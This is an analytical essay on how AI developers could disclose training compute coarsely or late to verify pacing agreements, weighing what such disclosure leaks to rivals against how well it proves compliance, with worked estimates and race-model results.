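# Coarse and delayed disclosure of AI training compute: what it hides from rivals and what it still proves

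## Training compute and why developers keep it private

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Compute is a rough gauge of the size of a training effort, so it comes up in proposals for competing AI companies to limit or pace their largest training runs. Each company would need some evidence that the others are complying. An exact compute figure would be evidence, but rivals could also use it to learn how a company builds its models, and most leading developers publish no figure. Coarse and delayed disclosure is a compromise between publishing an exact figure promptly and publishing nothing. A developer might state only that a run stayed under a threshold, give a range, publish the number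 late, or report it only as part of an industry total.

The idea matters in practice in 2026 because people inside the companies are asking for coordination. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for managing the speed of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not agree on what form the tools should take, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows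 for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking ranks whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). That month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan has companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and he expects voluntary standards to work better if evaluators stationed inside the companies can verify them. Such limits need a unit of measurement, and although there is no agreed unit for progress, training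 compute is an obvious candidate.

### Counting it

There are two common ways to estimate the compute of a training run. One starts from the model. A model consists largely of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the transformer models behind most language systems, the standard approximation is six operations per parameter per token. Passing a token through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition for each parameter), and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. So:

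training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only part of the network, the calculation includes only the parameters active on a given token.

The other method starts from the hardware:

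training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so it can perform at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Chips run below their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and the share of peak speed they reach is called utilisation. If 40,000 A100s run for 12 weeks at 40% utilisation, the total again comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

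The two answers agree here because the example is rigged. In a real case the agreement would be informative, since a developer that understated its compute would have to misstate the model or the hardware too. The same arithmetic also runs backwards: anyone who has the compute figure and the parameter count can solve for the training tokens. (Both methods leave open which runs belong in the total, an accounting question that matters a good deal once a developer is close to a limit.)

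### Why rivals would watch this number

Heim and Koessler were writing about regulators, but several of their reasons also apply to competitors. The most important for pacing is timing, because a developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts and calculate it before the model goes on sale. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and by then a run that broke the agreement is mostly finished.

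Compute is also hard to do without. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data, and better prediction tends to go with greater capability. A developer that keeps its architecture and training algorithm fixed and cuts compute to stay under a limit will generally get a weaker model, so it hasn't really evaded the limit.

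The weak point is the condition that a developer "keeps its architecture and training algorithm fixed". Methods improve, and a developer with better ones gets more from the same number of operations. Heim and Koessler treat this as a gradual change in what a threshold means, which seems fair for any one year. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so a cap on the main run would miss gains equal to roughly one to two years of growth. Rivals who track compute would therefore be measuring the largest input to a model rather than its abilities.

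### What a disclosure can vary in

"Disclose your training compute" leaves four choices open.

- **Precision.** A developer can give the exact figure, a rounded one, a range between two published limits, or only the side of a threshold on which the run fell.
- **Timing.** The figure can come out before the run, during it, at the model's release or years afterwards.
- **Whose figures go into it.** It may cover one run, everything a developer trained in a year, or the sum over several developers with nobody's share shown.
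- **Who receives it.** The public is one possible audience. Others are the other parties to an agreement, a government office, or a single auditor who passes on a vaguer statement.

Developers can combine restricted access, coarse figures and delayed release. An auditor might see the exact figure today, other companies might get a range next month, and the public might get the exact figure in two years.

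Each disclosure choice trades leakage against assurance. Leakage is what a rival learns beyond what it could already have estimated. Assurance is how strongly, and how soon, the disclosure supports the claim that a developer kept its commitment. Reducing leakage does not necessarily reduce assurance by the same amount. If a developer commits to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, it need only disclose whether it did. Publishing the exact figure would leak more information without making anyone more confident that the developer complied.

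A company can report a false compute figure, and it can tick a false "below the threshold" box even more easily. Its statement counts as proof only if records held by someone else, an inspector, a legal penalty or contradictory physical facts would make lying risky. Physical facts are a weaker check on coarse statements. An observer can compare an exact figure with the chips, the running time and the electricity bill, but a range that spans a factor of ten is consistent with almost any account of them.

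Heim and Koessler see it as a strength of compute that outside parties, such as cloud companies, could verify its use without disclosing proprietary details. That works when a developer rents its chips. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies, including six established technology firms, among them Google, Meta and xAI. All six said they used their own clusters, so no outside cloud company holds the records.

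### What developers have refused to publish

OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when it left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Leading developers had often published such details before then.

The best systematic evidence since is the annual index by Wan and colleagues, a team of university researchers, now in its third edition. The team defines 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company may or may not make public. Two team members score every indicator separately, and the companies can then contest the result. Nine indicators concern compute, including the number of operations in the final training run, the total including experiments, the number and type of chips, the duration and the energy use. For operations, the team asked for only one significant figure and accepted estimates.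 A company earns a point by stating a figure and a method, and the scoring criteria do not require evidence that the figure is right.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That drop overstates the change in company behaviour because the team rewrote the test. Of the indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified and only nine stayed the same. The sample also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entering for the first time. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before, so the team assembled the other six from public material. One company's disclosures are a better sign of retreat because they don't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

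Companies earned an average of 26% of the available points for compute. The most common disclosure was the name of the compute provider, which nine of the 13 companies gave.

| Company | Share of the nine compute indicators met, 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

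Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, stated the compute of their final training run. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million, both small sums by frontier standards. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to outside estimates, reveal the least. The two full disclosures show that publishing is feasible, but they come from companies that nobody would be asking to slow down.

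Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to all nine compute questions and gave no reasons. OpenAI's other answers include one coarse disclosure of sorts, a quotation from its launch material for the o3 model. The material claimed an additional order of magnitude of training compute in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Because the claim gives a ratio without a baseline figure, it can show customers progress but can't be used to check whether training stayed within a compute limit.

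In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google explained why it keeps the training compute of Gemini 2.5 Pro private. It said that FLOP figures, combined with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the training data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and that hostile actors might work out further details from them. It added that cumulative compute may be an increasingly flawed proxy for capability or risk as models become more efficient. Google also said that it endorses the measurement method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped to found, so the lack of a way to measure compute is not what prevents disclosure.

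Google refused to disclose its training compute even to one significant figure. That is not very coarse, since "5 × 10²⁵" means anything from 4.5 to 5.5 × 10²⁵, or within about 10% either way. A disclosure designed to win Google's agreement would have to be much coarser. Google's argument is also strongest against the index's full list of questions. Google published neither the parameter count nor the size of the training data. It named the type of chip and said that training ran across multiple pods of 8,960 chips each, but not how many pods or for how long. A pacing agreement that asked only for compute would give rivals the total while leaving most of the quantities behind it hidden, so Google's objection would still apply, but with less force.

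### Four motives that look alike from outside

A blank answer can have several causes, and coarser reporting does not help equally with all of them.

*Trade secrecy* is the best-documented reason for keeping training compute private. In addition to its answer on FLOP, Google declined to give the cost of the model because the figure could expose its research investments and product roadmaps to competitors. Wan and colleagues likewise suggest that companies investing very large amounts in compute see it as a core competitive advantage. Such secrets lose value over time, so delaying disclosure should help protect them, as should giving only rough figures.

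Security is a weaker argument for withholding training compute than for withholding other information. When Google refused to describe its training data, it said that attackers who know the sources can try to poison them. In its answers about compute, Google mentioned reverse engineering but did not describe a comparable way for attackers to use an operation count.

*Legal exposure* is also mostly a reason to withhold information other than compute. Wan and colleagues point to copyright suits as a reason to hide training data, and to liability as a reason to say little about risks. Compute carries its own legal risk in Europe, where the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that published a higher figure would be admitting that its model meets that threshold, although no company in the index gave this as its reason.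 The antitrust risk described in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* comes from coordination, whether or not anyone publishes a compute figure, because US competition law may treat a pact to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

The last motive is *avoiding embarrassment*, which companies are unlikely to admit to. A large compute figure for a mediocre model would make its developer look inefficient. Readers could also use the figure to estimate electricity use. The index's worked example converts 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into about 10,000 megawatt-hours with a single division. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key environmental information. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top, which fits the clustering of five Frontier Model Forum members in the middle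 of the table. This is a guess based on the scores, and other explanations would fit them as well.

Trade secrecy is the only one of the four reasons that a developer has spelled out specifically for compute. It depends on a factual claim about how much a competent rival could work out from the compute figure.

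## What rivals can infer from a compute figure

When Google declined to publish a FLOP figure because it might expose its approach, it was relying on a short piece of algebra. What a model can do depends on how much compute went into its training and on how well the developer used that compute. Effective compute combines the two. It is the amount that a fixed older method would have needed for the same result:

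effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency

An efficiency of 2 means the developer needed half as many operations as the older method would have. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, so rivals can already estimate the left-hand side from benchmark scores. Both terms on the right are private, but once the developer publishes its training compute, a rival can divide by it to get the efficiency. The efficiency is probably the more valuable secret, since a rival with enough money can buy compute but has to discover or copy better methods.

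### Solving for efficiency

The hard step is getting from scores to effective compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, describes one way to do this on its methods page, *Estimation*. For each benchmark, its researchers fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is public, such as Llama 3. They then use the curves to estimate a closed model's compute from its scores. Epoch used this method when it searched for models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found that several developers had published too little for a direct estimate.

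Treating the result as an estimate of actual training compute means assuming that the closed developer is about as efficient as the developers whose models the curves are based on. A rival who knows the true compute doesn't need that assumption. The rival can read effective compute from the curve and divide it by the true figure to get the closed developer's efficiency.

A hypothetical Developer A trains a model with 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP under an agreement that limits runs to 5 × 10²⁶. Outsiders believe the run used between 1 and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with probability spread evenly on a log scale (so 1 to 3 is as likely as 3 to 9). A's benchmark scores match what the reference method would reach with 10²⁷ FLOP, but this estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

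| What the rival knows | Lowest efficiency | Highest efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and the outside range | 0.6 | 20 |
| Benchmark scores and A's exact figure | 1.5 | 5.9 |

The rival learns from the disclosure that A's methods are at least one and a half times as good as the reference, whereas before it couldn't tell whether they were better.

A rival who uses an outside estimate of compute to calculate a developer's efficiency will often be reasoning in a circle. If the estimate came from benchmark scores, it already assumed typical efficiency, so the calculation will return typical efficiency whatever the truth is. For the same reason, Epoch AI warns researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute. A disclosed figure doesn't depend on the scores, so it is more useful to a rival than an equally accurate outside estimate.

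People already do the division above informally for Grok 4, the model that xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that its training took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and listed it as the largest known run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some observers suspect xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

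But the efficiency figure combines the effects of architecture, data quality, training after the main run and how long the model can reason during the test, so a rival can't tell which of these produced the gain. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, argues that competitors can copy data by querying a model through its public interface, but can't extract training tricks or small architectural improvements that way. If he is right, rivals can infer from a high efficiency figure that better methods exist, but not what those methods are.

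Knowing that much can still save a rival money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. A competitor that learns what works could skip some of that research, and Denain and Wu list merely learning that something is possible as one way this happens.

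Their evidence that followers save money is weak. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, fits this prediction at 22.6%, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI, but the share for Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is 12.3%. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive, which seems right because it rests on estimates for three companies, with wide error bars.

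### Size, data, money and the next run

A compute figure also constrains the model's size. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, and Patel puts frontier training sets somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. If the range is 30 to 300 trillion, the outside estimate of A's compute implies a model with between 56 billion and 5 trillion active parameters. The exact figure narrows that to between 190 billion and 1.9 trillion.

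A rival can go further by guessing how A balanced size against data. A common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss out of a given amount of compute is 20 tokens per parameter, which would give A about 1.7 trillion parameters and 34 trillion tokens. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards. At 100 tokens per parameter, A would have about 750 billion parameters and 75 trillion tokens. The price and speed of A's product offer hints about which is closer, and once a rival settles on a size, the amount of data follows. (All of this assumes that the main run dominates the total. If A spent a large part of its compute on reinforcement learning, the six-operations formula no longer applies to the whole figure.)

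Converting operations into money takes one more formula, which Denain and Wu use:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, utilisation of 15–35% for the main run and a price of $1.50–3.00 per hour. On those assumptions, A's run cost between $0.4 billion and $1.9 billion, with a middle value near $0.9 billion. The disclosure removes the ninefold uncertainty about compute but leaves a nearly fivefold uncertainty about chips and prices. If this was A's only final run that year and took 9.6–22.6% of its research compute spending, as final runs did at the three companies above, the middle value implies a research compute budget of roughly $4–9 billion.

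Rivals already have better evidence of some developers' budgets than a FLOP figure would give them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. The filing does not show how Anthropic divides the compute between training and research.

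An exact figure seems most useful to a competitor for predicting the next run. A's 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP leaves room for a run about 1.5 times as large before it reaches the limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that pace A would reach the limit in about three months. A rival can then predict that A will soon have to improve its models through better methods or press for a higher limit. If the figure were 1.2 × 10²⁶, the rival would expect that A could still train a much larger model within the limit.

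### How much is already public

A disclosure leaks only what it adds to outside estimates, so leakage depends on how good those estimates are. Epoch AI estimates training compute from details of the model where it can, and otherwise from the hardware used. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an early image model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch multiplied that time by the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When a developer has published neither kind of detail, Epoch falls back on benchmark scores.

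Each entry in the database carries a grade that stands for a 90% confidence interval.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 either way | a directly reported figure, or one that needs only a guess at utilisation |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | some important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | credible guesses at training time and hardware |

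The compute estimate for GPT-4 is rated Speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The interval extends by a factor of 31 in each direction, so the top is almost a thousand times the bottom.

The outside range for Developer A is a factor of three on either side of 3 × 10²⁶, which matches Epoch's best grade. Estimates for most closed frontier models would probably get a worse grade, so an exact figure would tend to reveal more about a real developer than about A.

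The leak for A can be measured in bits, each of which halves the range of possibilities. On a log scale, the outside range from 1 to 9 × 10²⁶ covers 0.954 powers of ten. A published figure of 3.4 × 10²⁶ means a value between 3.35 and 3.45 × 10²⁶, which covers 0.0128. The first range is about 75 times as wide as the second, so the leak is log₂ 75, or 6.2 bits. Averaged over every two-digit figure that A might have reported, it is 6.0 bits. If outsiders had started from a Speculative interval centred on the same value, the leak would have been 7.9 bits.

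Checking the commitment only requires knowing whether A is under the limit. Outsiders already put the chance of that at 73% (log 5 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.73), and a truthful yes or no can convey at most one bit on average. The remaining five or so bits leak information that isn't needed to check the commitment.

Bits are an imperfect measure of harm, however, because every halving of a rival's uncertainty counts as one bit, whether or not it matters to the rival. A rival cares a lot whether A used 3 or 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but hardly at all whether it used 3.4 or 3.5 × 10²⁶. Suppose A rounds to one significant figure and reports "3 × 10²⁶". The leak falls from 6.2 bits to 2.7, but the rival's range for A's efficiency only widens from 1.5–5.9 to 1.4–8, because the uncertainty in the benchmark reading was already larger than the uncertainty from rounding. Light rounding can therefore greatly reduce the number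 of bits leaked while doing little to protect what A wanted to hide.

Outsiders know more about a developer's total computing capacity than about any single run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI made this easier to estimate by publishing its electrical capacity, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company.

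Rivals can't infer a run's compute from these totals. At 40% utilisation, a fleet of 1.74 million H100s would perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in under six days. Capacity on that scale hardly limits the size of a single run, so the size reflects how the developer chose to divide its chips among training, experiments and customers. A figure for one run reveals that choice, and is most informative for a developer like Google, whose internal allocation is hardest for outsiders to see.

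### How fast compute and efficiency grow

Estimates of how fast training compute is growing broadly agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about fivefold growth a year for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI gives the same rate since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, and Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of fourfold is at the low end of that interval. The Safety Report also says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

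Estimates for efficiency vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks this more directly by looking for later models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. The implied savings ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median around 10. The researchers had few data points and call the method quite unreliable, so this is weak evidence for a rate above six, but it shows that the public record leaves the rate very uncertain.

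A deeper problem is that efficiency may vary with the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how much compute different methods need to reach the same loss, which is the error a model makes when it predicts text. An earlier study had put the gain over ten years at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. At a loss typical of very small transformers, trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the researchers measured a gain of only 7.9 times over an LSTM, an older kind of network. They explain the gap by scale. At 2023 levels of compute, they attribute 72% of the gain (measured in logs) to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data.

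If that is right, a rival who works out that A is three times as efficient as the reference at 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP can't assume the ratio will hold at five times the compute. The inference is more reliable for the run A disclosed than for A's next run, which the rival cares about more.

The wide range for efficiency also makes an exact compute figure informative. Multiplying fivefold annual growth in training compute by two- to sixfold growth in efficiency gives effective compute that grows 10 to 30 times a year. On a log scale, training compute accounts for 47% to 70% of that growth. The rest comes from efficiency improvements that compute reports don't capture, and a competitor can't work out a particular developer's share by assuming the industry average, because that average is so uncertain.

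### What OpenAI gave away in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published internal figures that bear directly on this inference (date from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. A base model is the result of the main training run, before the developer adds reasoning and other skills.

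Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over every token in a test set. If the logarithms are natural, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% on the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%. The test set was a snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

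| Model or range | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 |
| The OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He concedes that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judges that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

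Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded in a statement quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. He said Microsoft had tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and that its score was similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and suggested that a wider comparison might need a measure per byte of text, because other developers use different tokenizers.

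Neither company published training compute alongside the loss. The two figures together would have told rivals far more than either does alone. Scaling laws commonly take the form:

loss = floor + k × (training compute × efficiency)^(−α)

The floor is the part of the text that no model could predict. A rival can estimate k and α from its own runs, then use the loss to calculate the product of compute and efficiency. It can't infer efficiency from compute alone, but it can solve for efficiency if it knows both compute and loss. This estimate is cleaner than one from benchmarks because a base model's loss doesn't reflect anything the developer did after the main run.

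When two developers reach the same loss on the same test, a rival can compare their efficiency without the formula. If A reaches a loss of 0.82 with 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a competitor needed 6.8 × 10²⁶, A's pretraining is twice as efficient. This comparison doesn't require knowing the floor, which Pachocki says nobody knows. The losses do have to match closely, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A small difference in loss can reflect a large difference in effective compute, so "the same ballpark" may be too loose.

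OpenAI's losses improved sharply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and compute investments, and to a lesser extent to automation, but does not say how much came from research and how much from compute. The compute series, with a figure for each model, would also have let competitors work out that split.

From the release alone, rivals mainly learn the shape of OpenAI's progress, because they can't place their own models on OpenAI's scale without the test set. Microsoft can make that comparison, and by publishing the result it told everyone else roughly where it stands relative to OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the release proves such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. It is some evidence of that, but Pachocki said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and the drawbacks could be greater for another company. Mowshowitz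 also thinks that securities law may keep Anthropic from publishing an equivalent before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

The series has known defects as a measure of progress. Reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite almost three years of progress between them. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI trends, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) supports this mathematically, showing that the more accurate of two models will not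 always have the lower perplexity, because justified confidence also lowers perplexity.

These defects weaken perplexity more as a basis for a limit than as information for competitors. A developer with its own base models can separate pretraining from reasoning and will understand what the number leaves out.

### Whether leakage makes a race more dangerous

Leakage can harm the developer that discloses. It could also harm everyone else, if companies that know each other's positions take bigger risks to get ahead. Two formal models of technology races address this possibility.

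*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

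Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can accept defeat, with an expected payoff of (1 − e) × s. Or it can win by being less safe than the leader by slightly more than g, with an expected payoff of about s − g. Winning this way is the better choice whenever s is greater than g ÷ e, so the leader can't be safer than that without giving the other team a reason to cut corners. If the teams discover they are level, g is zero and both cut safety to nothing.

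The model has three settings: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), they know only their own, or they know everyone's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger rises the more teams know. But AI companies already know a good deal about themselves, so what disclosure changes is the step from knowing one's own capability to knowing everyone's. Solving the model for two teams with e = 0.5 gives these chances of disaster:

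| What the teams know | Maximum capability 0.5 (corner-cutting decides the race) | Maximum capability 3 (skill decides the race) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns. In the first, where corner-cutting decides the race, teams that can't see each other already gamble heavily, and disclosure lowers the risk because a leader sometimes finds that it has room to be careful. In the second, where skill decides the race, teams that can't see each other are usually cautious, and disclosure doubles the risk by revealing the occasional close contest.

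*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds the same two opposing effects in a more general model, where a higher score improves a team's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. Rivals sacrifice more safety when they learn that they are close, and less when they learn that they are far apart. So there is no general result that either secrecy or openness about capabilities makes a race safer.

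Applying either model to compute takes some care, because the teams in them learn about capability. Rivals can measure a released model's capability by using it, so the compute figure mostly changes their view of what the developer can do next. Figures for runs still in progress would reveal more about who is ahead, so any effect on risk-taking is likely to be larger for those. A limit complicates this further by pushing developers towards similar amounts of compute. Two companies that both report figures just under 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP learn that neither has a lead in compute, and teams in these models cut corners when they learn that they are close in capability.

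The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't make agreements, so the paper also leaves out the reason for disclosing compute, which is to show rivals that a company is keeping one. A company that slows down only if the others do might take fewer risks after seeing a rival's figure below the agreed limit, even if it also learned from that figure that the race was close.

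## Reporting only whether a threshold was crossed

A threshold report states only whether a run exceeded a set amount of compute. Developer A, whose hypothetical run used 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would report only "below" if the agreed limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Setting up the report

The parties have to settle where the threshold lies, what counts as one run, when the answer is due and how much error to accept. The threshold should normally be the limit itself. A round number borrowed from existing laws would prove little about compliance with a limit set at a different level.

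Defining a run is harder, because a model may go through a main run, reinforcement learning and several rounds of further training after release, and its developer may have started from a saved copy of an older model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act, treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and everything the developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. This stops a developer from resetting the compute count by renaming the model. But a developer that keeps training one model for years will eventually cross any fixed threshold without ever doing a large run, so a pacing agreement would also need a rule for when the count starts again.

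A report made before training is a forecast, while one made afterwards is more reliable but may come too late to be useful. The Commission expects a developer to estimate its total training compute before the large run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, and notify the Commission if the total is set to cross the threshold. A pacing agreement could copy this procedure and add a confirmation at the end of the run.

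Under the EU's AI Act, a developer reports only when it crosses the threshold, so the lack of a report can mean that it stayed below, that it is late or that it is breaking the law. A threshold-only scheme should instead require every developer to report each quarter, whether or not it has trained anything, so that the others would notice a missing report. A quarterly statement covering all runs also avoids revealing to rivals when each run begins.

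The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30%. If A's agreement allowed the same margin, a developer whose estimate was just under 5 × 10²⁶ could have used about 6.5 × 10²⁶. At fivefold growth a year, that difference is about two months of growth. The parties could instead let a developer say "below" only if its estimate plus the margin is under the limit, so the estimate could be at most 3.8 × 10²⁶. A would meet this test, but a developer that used 4.5 × 10²⁶ would have to measure more carefully before it could say "below".

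Some estimation methods are too rough to show whether a run crossed a threshold. The counting rules in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allow developers to multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed as an initial screen. At 40% utilisation, this method would put A's run at 8.5 × 10²⁶, well over the limit. It could clear only runs whose actual compute was below 2 × 10²⁶.

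A might then report, "No model we trained this quarter has passed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, counted under the agreed rules and allowing for an error of 30%."

### What "below" proves

In the running example, outsiders estimate A's compute at between 1 and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and start out 73% confident that A stayed within the limit. If they believe A's report, its effect on that confidence depends heavily on where the threshold is.

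| Threshold (FLOP) | A's truthful answer | Chance that A kept the limit of 5 × 10²⁶ | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | above | 73% | 0 bits |
| 10²⁶ | above | 73% | 0 bits |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | above | 61% | 0.55 bits |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | below | 100% | 0.45 bits |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | below | 77% | 0.08 bits |
| 10²⁷ | below | 73% | 0 bits |

Reporting that compute was below a threshold set at the limit shows that the developer complied and leaks 0.45 bits, compared with 6.2 for the exact figure. A report of "above" would have leaked 1.9 bits, because outsiders expected it less. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁶ leaks slightly more than one at the limit and makes an honest developer look less trustworthy than if it had said nothing. The legal thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ do no harm, but they only confirm what outsiders already believed.

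A also keeps its efficiency mostly secret. Rivals could already place it between 0.6 and 20 times that of the reference method. Reporting only that A's compute was below the threshold raises the lower bound to 1 and leaves the upper bound at 20. Reporting the exact figure would have narrowed the range to 1.5–5.9.

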